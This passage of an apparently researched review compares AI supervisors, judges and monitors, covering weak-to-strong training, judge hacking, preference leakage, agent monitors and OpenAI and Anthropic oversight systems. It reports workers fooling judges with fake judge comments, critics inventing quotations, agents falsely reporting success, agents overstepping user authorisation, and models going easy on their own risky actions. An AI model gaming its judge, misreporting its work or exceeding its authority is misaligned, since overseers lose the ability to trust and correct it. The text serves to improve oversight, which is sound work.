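The researchers then separated the two sources of improvement. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could get right after training on correct labels. The supervisor could not have taught it those answers. The student was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong when trained on correct labels, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, since the tasks have only two answers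 and a second training run can change a student's answer to a hard question.

The finding is a correlation across small models, so it doesn't prove that a different supervisor would have taught a given student more. But it is a reason to prefer, among supervisors of similar accuracy, the one that is strong where the student is weak.

### Assigning specialists to training data

If supervisors are strong in different domains, each could label the data in its own domain. But it is hard to know which supervisor should label each example when the data is unlabelled. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, used the student model to assign each example to a supervisor.

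They tested the method on image recognition. The supervisors were versions of AlexNet, an old and fairly weak image model, and the student was built on the much stronger DINOv2. They divided the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset among two, four or eight specialists, so that with eight specialists each one covered 125 categories. Training went as follows:

1. The student trains on labels from a single generalist supervisor.
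2. The student predicts a category for each image, and the method picks the specialist whose output is closest to that prediction.
3. The chosen specialist labels the image. The method discards labels that differ too much from the student's own predictions.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

The student model can choose a suitable specialist without being able to produce the right answer itself. For example, it may identify a dog in a picture but not the breed, which is enough to choose the specialist in dogs. But if it misclassifies the dog as a cat, it may choose a specialist that was never trained on the right category.

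With perfect assignment, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. When the student made the assignments, the improvement was about two-thirds as large. Using eight specialists and filtering out doubtful labels raised the performance gap recovered by more than 15% compared with using one generalist.

This experiment comes closest to assigning training supervisors by their strengths, but its specialists had separate domains that together covered every category. Language models' strengths overlap and leave some domains uncovered, and Liu and Alahi did not test the method on language.

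### Which errors the student can absorb

Even within one domain, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can learn.

Two supervisors with the same average error can affect a student differently. Suppose the student predicts house prices from floor area alone and can represent only a straight-line relationship. One supervisor overestimates the price of every house with an even street number and underestimates the others by the same amount. The student can't represent street numbers, so these errors cancel out with enough examples. The other supervisor puts too high a price on each extra square metre. The student can represent that error exactly, so it learns all of it.

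The exact result is for a projection student, which learns whichever function it can represent that comes closest to the labels. With all errors measured as average squared errors,

Student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

The part that it can't represent drops out. Li and Cai give an example in which the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels:

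| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisor's total error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second case | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, but the student ends up better than its supervisor in the first and worse in the second.

The same reasoning applies when several supervisors' labels are averaged. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be wrong for training, because they give a supervisor less influence for making errors that the student would not have learned.

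A developer can't find out which case applies by looking only at unlabelled examples, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them. Li and Cai prove this by constructing two situations in which all of that evidence is identical and only the unseen correct answers differ. Applying the formula to their construction gives these student errors:

| Supervision | Student's error in situation 1 | Student's error in situation 2 |
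|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 alone | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 alone | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mix of both | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best mix for situation 1 (five parts to three, favouring supervisor 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Best mix for situation 2 (five parts to three, favouring supervisor 2) | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Choosing the wrong single supervisor nearly doubles the error, and you could not tell which one is wrong from any amount of unlabelled data. The equal mix is safe here because the supervisors' largest errors are in opposite directions. It would help much less if they shared their errors.

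A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose the supervisors. The expected loss from weighting the supervisors imperfectly falls in proportion to the number of labels and rises with the number of supervisors, but it doesn't depend on the student model's size.

These results cover only linear learners, whose predictions change in direct proportion to the labels, and all of the paper's experiments use synthetic data. Fine-tuning all of a language model's weights is not linear. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a simple nonlinear case, in which a student learns an easy, task-specific pattern from its teacher and keeps a harder pattern from its earlier training that the teacher never learned. So a nonlinear student can also improve on its teacher, but nobody has extended Li and Cai's exact formula to language models.

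The practical lesson probably still applies. A developer can train a small trial student on each candidate's labels, then test the students on questions with known answers. This directly measures each supervisor's effect on its student, so the developer doesn't have to assume which errors the student will learn.

### When the worker learns to fool its judge

When a judge's scores serve as the reward, the worker's own attempts determine which of the judge's errors matter. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the size of this effect with different judges. The workers were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote eight solutions at a time to each school mathematics problem, and training shifted them towards the solutions that the judge scored above the group's average. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer,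 and it stayed unchanged during training.

There were 12 pairings of worker and judge. At the start of each, Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the worker's correct solutions. The depth of exploitation is then how far the false acceptance rate rises, as a share of how far it could rise:

Depth = (false acceptance rate late in training − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

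A depth of 0 means the judge is no easier to fool than before, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is a depth of 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. The 0.5-billion-parameter worker, which solved 33% of a separate set of problems before training, gave these results:

| Judge | AUC at the start | False acceptance rate, start to late training | Depth | Worker's accuracy after training |
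|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% to 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% to 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% to 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% to 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% to 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% to 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% to 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

No judge made either worker clearly better at new problems, and the weaker judges made the smaller worker much worse. When Wang used correct answers as the reward instead, the larger worker's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it was capable of improving. The smaller worker showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But its accuracy stayed near 32%, which shows that the judge caused the drop to 2%.

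Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. For example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a solution in which the worker correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher starting AUC tended to be exploited less deeply (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth of exploitation and the capability gap between judge and worker was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance.

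Even so, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The study calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the worker's accuracy, and with only two workers, the gap and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. One comparison does count against the gap explanation. Qwen2.5-3B had a wider lead over the smaller worker than Qwen2.5-7B had over the larger one, yet the smaller worker fooled its judge more deeply and about 3.5 times sooner, so a wide lead was not enough to protect the judge.

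A judge's AUC only partly explains how deeply it is fooled. Qwen2.5-3B was fooled more deeply than Llama-3.1-8B, though their AUCs were almost the same. Among the three judges with 7–8 billion parameters, the depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. The least exploited, Qwen2.5-7B, was the only one of the three from the worker's family, so a developer who avoided judges from that family would have chosen a worse one here.

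These results come from small models on one kind of problem, and every judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. Judges that reason first may hold up better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to train workers on tasks whose answers no program can check. Workers trained against non-reasoning judges exploited them severely, while those trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B. But gpt-oss-120B can also be fooled, and the paper reports that some of the improvement came from adversarial outputs.

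### Training against a judge that the worker overtakes

Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its worker, and it solved the problems about as well as the worker did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that becomes the weaker model during training. The worker was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could itself solve 66.7% of problems resembling those in a difficult American mathematics competition. The worker started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

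The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

- **Judge alone:** the judge reads the worker's solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate:** a critic first writes a short argument against the solution, and the judge reads both. The critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution. The same model plays worker and critic, and training improves it in both roles.
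- **Correct answers:** a program compares the final answer with the right one. This shows roughly how much the worker could improve with a perfect reward.

With the judge alone, the worker's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The worker had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

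With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who has to rely on a judge usually has no correct answers for deciding when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy declines after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

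They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Workers exploited this judge faster, but letting the worker reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. This fits Wang's finding that less skilled judges are exploited more, but it can't show whether lower skill or the wider capability gap was the cause, because weakening a judge changes both.

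In debate, a second model, the critic, can also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the worker had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions like the word limit, debate training would by default produce a critic that exploits the judge. They tested only mathematics, where a convincing argument is easier to check than one about, say, the quality of an essay.

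When choosing a judge, a developer should therefore consider how capable the worker will be at the end of training, not only at the start. Flash Lite would have passed a comparison with the untrained worker. The developer can repeat the test on a sample of the worker's answers at intervals, and stop training or replace the judge if its false acceptance rate rises.

### Judges that favour students of their own data

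A judge can also favour another model that was trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 requests. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

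The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time, and Gemini prefers those same answers 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average of this excess and the equivalent one for Gemini and its student.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
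|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores don't show that Gemini is the biased judge, even though both high-scoring pairs include it. If the two students' win rates add up to 100%, the two excesses come from the same disagreement, and we can't tell from the score which judge caused it. GPT-4o and Llama barely disagreed, but that may be because they favour similar answers, so a low score doesn't guarantee that either judge is neutral.

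For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model that had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

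The second row matters most for anyone who trains on data of uncertain origin. The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, so a dataset from an apparently unrelated model can still favour a particular judge if that model learned from the judge.

Leakage also depended heavily on how the supervisor's output was used in training. Students that imitated the supervisor's answers had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students that learned from the supervisor's choice between two answers. A model therefore seems to pass on much more of its style by writing training data than by judging answers. Mixing in other data reduced the effect roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

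Judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer won't detect the problem. However, a small classifier could tell which of the three models had taught a student 82.4% of the time. Style explained much of the leakage. Removing style from the answers in a repeat of the GPT and Gemini comparison cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

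A model that writes training data should therefore not judge the model trained on it, and neither should a close relative of the data-writing model or a model that learned from it. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so using an unrelated judge matters most for tasks such as writing. On questions with definite answers, a developer may reasonably accept a related judge if it is clearly more accurate.

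A judge that supplied the reward shouldn't assess the finished worker, since the worker has had thousands of attempts at finding the judge's errors. An unrelated judge is better but may still be fooled. When Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges, those that had fooled the smallest judge rarely fooled Llama, but those that had fooled the two larger judges sometimes did. A second model's approval may therefore be less reliable when the worker has learned to fool a more skilled judge. For the final assessment, a developer needs some questions with known correct answers that were not used in the training data or the reward.

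## Choosing supervisors for agents at work

A supervisor that watches an agent has to make decisions before the work is complete, unlike one that grades finished answers. Suppose an agent in a shop's back office is about to refund a customer €134. The supervisor can see what the agent has done so far but not what it will do next. If it waits, it may learn that the refund was wrong only after the money has gone. If it objects to a correct refund, it may disrupt a job that was going well.

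*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately tests what a supervisor can judge before, during and after a run. Even the complete record of a run can mislead a supervisor that trusts the agent's own account. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent reporting success. The study's monitor, which tracked the agent's behaviour during the run, caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end. It raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

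### When stepping in does more harm than good

During a run, a false alarm can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple formula for the overall effect:

Change in success rate = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate

The failure and success rates are those of the agent working alone. The recovery rate is the share of its failures that the supervisor turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of its successes that the supervisor turns into failures. Supervision helps only if

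Failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a supervisor fixes 30% of the failures but ruins 10% of the successes. The success rate changes by 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.10, a loss of 2 percentage points. At these rates, the supervisor would help an agent that fails more than 25% of its tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic achieved an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require combining several documents, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's at 70%. The critic was slightly less accurate on MiniMax's runs, but the difference was probably too small to explain the 26-point drop.

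The critic did help on simulated household tasks, where agents usually fail. In a trial with Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate 12% and the disruption rate 56%. The last two rates put the break-even failure rate at 82%, below the actual 89%, so the formula predicted a benefit. On the full set of tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The disruption rate depends on how often the supervisor raises an alarm and what happens afterward. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess loss from intervening by a factor of 3 to 13. But under the study's main conditions, no monitor had a clearly lower loss than never intervening.

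### Measuring the damage a supervisor prevents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the effect of an intervention by running the same job with and without it. Their workers handled refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Before each action that the worker could not undo, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could replace only one action per run, and it did not know whether the run would fail. The scoring then worked as follows:

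1. Restore the shop to its exact state before the action.
2. Carry out the supervisor's replacement and let the same worker finish the job. Do this five times.
3. Restore the shop again, carry out the worker's original action and let the worker finish, also five times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first, and deduct 5 points for the interruption.

In one case, a worker had calculated a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Several models read the failed run afterwards and replaced the email. The worker then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once when it repeated its own email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund just before the email, and the worker never succeeded. The worker succeeded three times out of five with the original refund, so the comparison shows that Gemini's correction did harm, which a count of successful repairs alone would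 not have shown.

Five models supervised the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. The net score in the table is the average over all 87 runs, and the effect on failing runs excludes the penalty for interrupting.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | False alarms, out of 25 | Tokens written per check |
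|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 | 1,008 |

Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini was significantly ahead of two of the bottom three, and DeepSeek was significantly ahead only of GPT-6.1 Sol. The two leaders did not differ significantly from each other, nor did the bottom three.

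All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mostly in when they intervened and what correction they made, and much less in whether they noticed that something was wrong.

False alarms did almost no harm here, unlike in Vasudev and colleagues' tests, probably partly because these supervisors supplied a specific action, often a refund or email much like the worker's own, instead of just a warning. It also helped that Canale and Soulis kept successful runs only if the worker still succeeded at least 80% of the time after a restart, which made those runs unusually hard to derail. Failures made up 71% of the runs, far more than most developers would accept from an agent in use, so the average benefit looks larger than it would be in practice.

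### More reasoning or more skill

The two highest-scoring supervisors also wrote far more than the others at each check, so their lead may come as much from the amount of reasoning as from skill. Ranking the five supervisors by tokens written gives nearly the same order as ranking them by score (rank correlation 0.8), but five models are too few to rule out chance.

Canale and Soulis varied the amount of reasoning in a test related to live supervision, but not in live supervision itself. In this test, a model read a complete failed run and proposed one correction. Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from +32.3 to +47.4 points when its reasoning rose from about 3,900 to 47,600 tokens, a statistically significant gain. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from +40.6 to +45.2 points when its reasoning rose from about 280 to 3,400 tokens, but this gain could be due to chance.

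Haiku may therefore have placed third in live supervision because its reasoning setting was below the maximum. That explanation works less well for GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote only about 1,000 tokens per check even at its highest setting.

With the extra reasoning, DeepSeek wrote about 79,000 tokens per run, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a small model isn't necessarily a cheap supervisor. A fair comparison would test candidates at the same cost or the same delay, as well as at their best settings.

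GPT-6.1 Sol's results also point to a problem with timing. It scored +45.2 when it repaired failed runs after reading them, but +30.6 when it intervened in the same runs live. This was the only significant gap among the four models that did both jobs. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, Sol made the worker read something, such as an order or a policy, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene earlier. The worker then had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. A developer who chose a supervisor for its ability to explain past failures would have overrated Sol as a live supervisor.

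These results also complicate the advice to use an unrelated supervisor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna produced the rest, so as supervisor DeepSeek was mostly correcting its own work. The workers ran without reasoning, while the supervisors reasoned before deciding. A model can evidently catch many of its own mistakes when it reasons more while checking than it did while working. The experiment can't show how many more an equally careful model from another family would have caught.

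### When a model reviews an action it has just taken

DeepSeek's checks took place in a separate conversation, but many coding agents review their work in the same conversation where they did it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes models more lenient. The study kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared, so this effect differs from self-preference in judging finished outputs, which concerns the text being judged.

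They tested ten models on software fixes, insecure code and risky uses of a computer or email account. There were three formats:

- **New conversation:** the user presents the action and asks for a rating.
- **Earlier turn:** the action appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one test, GPT-5 rated fixes that it had written for real software problems, and the projects' own test suites showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated the fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation, and to 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn as the rating. GPT-5 mainly raised its ratings of the failing fixes, which are the ones a supervisor needs to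 catch.

Some effects were much larger. In one test on insecure code, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a change that followed harmful instructions planted in the project's files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of sending confidential documents outside a company at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the action appeared as its own. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

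Lack of skill can't explain this leniency, because GPT-5 could identify the failing fixes in a new conversation. The format alone doesn't explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes with an AUC of 0.99 even when they appeared as Sonnet's own earlier replies. In the coding tests, the leniency was strongest when the model rating an action had actually produced it.

Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect, typically changing average scores by less than half a point out of 10. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment and biases the judgement that follows, but their study doesn't establish the internal cause. A model that has just acted has both cues, since the action is its own and the conversation presents it that way. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason produced no consistent improvement, so the extra reasoning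 that may have helped in live supervision doesn't reliably correct this bias.

The simplest remedy is to copy the record and the proposed action into a new conversation, which requires processing the record again. This removes the leniency caused by the format, but the supervisor still has the same knowledge as the worker and can share its errors. A developer can tell the two problems apart by having the candidate rate the worker's real actions both in the original conversation and in a new one. Mistakes that disappear in the new conversation point to leniency, while those that remain point to a lack of skill or a shared error.

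The test has to use actions that the supervisor will judge. Sonnet's 0.99 on GPT-5's code would be a misleading estimate of how well GPT-5 reviews its own work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is still unknown.

### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

OpenAI uses its most capable models to review the coding agents that its staff use. When OpenAI described the system, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which newer models have since overtaken. The reviewer covers 99.9% of this traffic and reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. Serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, which may limit the damage but is too slow to stop a single harmful command.

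With this arrangement, the supervisor has a nearly complete record of the work and understands it well. A researcher on the project argues that capability is the right priority for now, because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is agents trying too hard to finish the task. For example, some agents tried to upload files to the public internet.

The weakness of this setup is that the reviewer and the agent come from the same developer and may be the same model. If both treat a risky workaround as a reasonable way to finish a job, the reviewer will let it pass. OpenAI also has other models, including older ones, review each run. These models may make somewhat different errors from the agent, but they are still OpenAI models.

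The reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate because employees report only what they notice. To measure shared errors, people would need to examine a sample of runs without relying on either the reviewer or the agent.

### Anthropic's check before risky actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have a model approve risky actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without a check. Most other actions first go through a fast filter, and the model reasons about an action only if the filter flags it.

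The supervisor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the verdict, and the results of its actions. Including them made the check less accurate on a test of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
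| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would face on average 17 mistaken blocks from the filter alone, but fewer than one from the full check. After a mistaken block, the agent usually just has to try again, because it receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control passes to the user. The full check interrupts less often but also lets more overeager actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its margin of error is about 10 points.

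In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because the agent and its supervisor are both Claude models, they may well misread such requests in the same way, even when the supervisor can't see the agent's explanations.

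The realistic alternative to an AI supervisor is often an inattentive person. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval requests. They caught 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding their approval to the check would have helped very little. But they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

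### A stronger model as adviser

A stronger model can supervise without checking every action. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model that does the whole task and calls a stronger one for guidance when needed. The stronger model reads the record so far and returns a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop, and the cheaper model then continues.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an adviser. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives later figures from Anthropic's developer team for Claude Fable 5, which the worker consulted roughly once per task.

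| Worker and adviser | Test | Performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Software problems in nine languages | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Difficult web research | 41.2%, compared with 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% below Sonnet alone, but above Haiku alone |
| Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | Difficult software problems | About 92% of Fable 5's | 63% of Fable 5's |

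The combination can cost less than the worker alone because good advice shortens the job. But the first comparison doesn't isolate the adviser's effect, because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and only the advised version received Anthropic's suggested coding instructions.

The worker decides when to consult the adviser, so the adviser may never see a mistake the worker doesn't suspect. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* therefore suggests instructing the worker to consult the adviser before it commits to an approach and again before it declares the job done. The best timing depends on the model and the task. A reminder to consult early raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points in one test but slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where workers normally waited until at least their seventh turn to consult the adviser, the reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Stricter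 instructions to consult raised Haiku's coding performance by about 7.5 points but lowered its web research performance by about 4 points.

The adviser receives the worker's record as quoted material in a separate context. This resembles the new conversation in Khullar and colleagues' study, so it should avoid much of the leniency of self-review, even when a model advises another copy of itself. However, the adviser also reads the worker's explanations, which may mislead it, and it has no tools for checking facts. It can still tell the worker to check them. In Canale and Soulis's test, two models that could not read images were good at repairing failures involving images, often because the repair only required the worker to open one.

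Anthropic's adviser tool follows the rule of using the stronger model. In Claude Code, Anthropic ranks its models by capability, and the adviser must rank at least as high as the worker, even if a lower-ranked model is better in the worker's domain. All the pairs that Anthropic lists for the tool are Claude models, so a developer who wants an adviser with different strengths or different errors has to build the exchange separately. It is probably simplest to add an unrelated model at the check before the job is declared done, when the worker has saved its output and a second opinion no longer risks disrupting the work.
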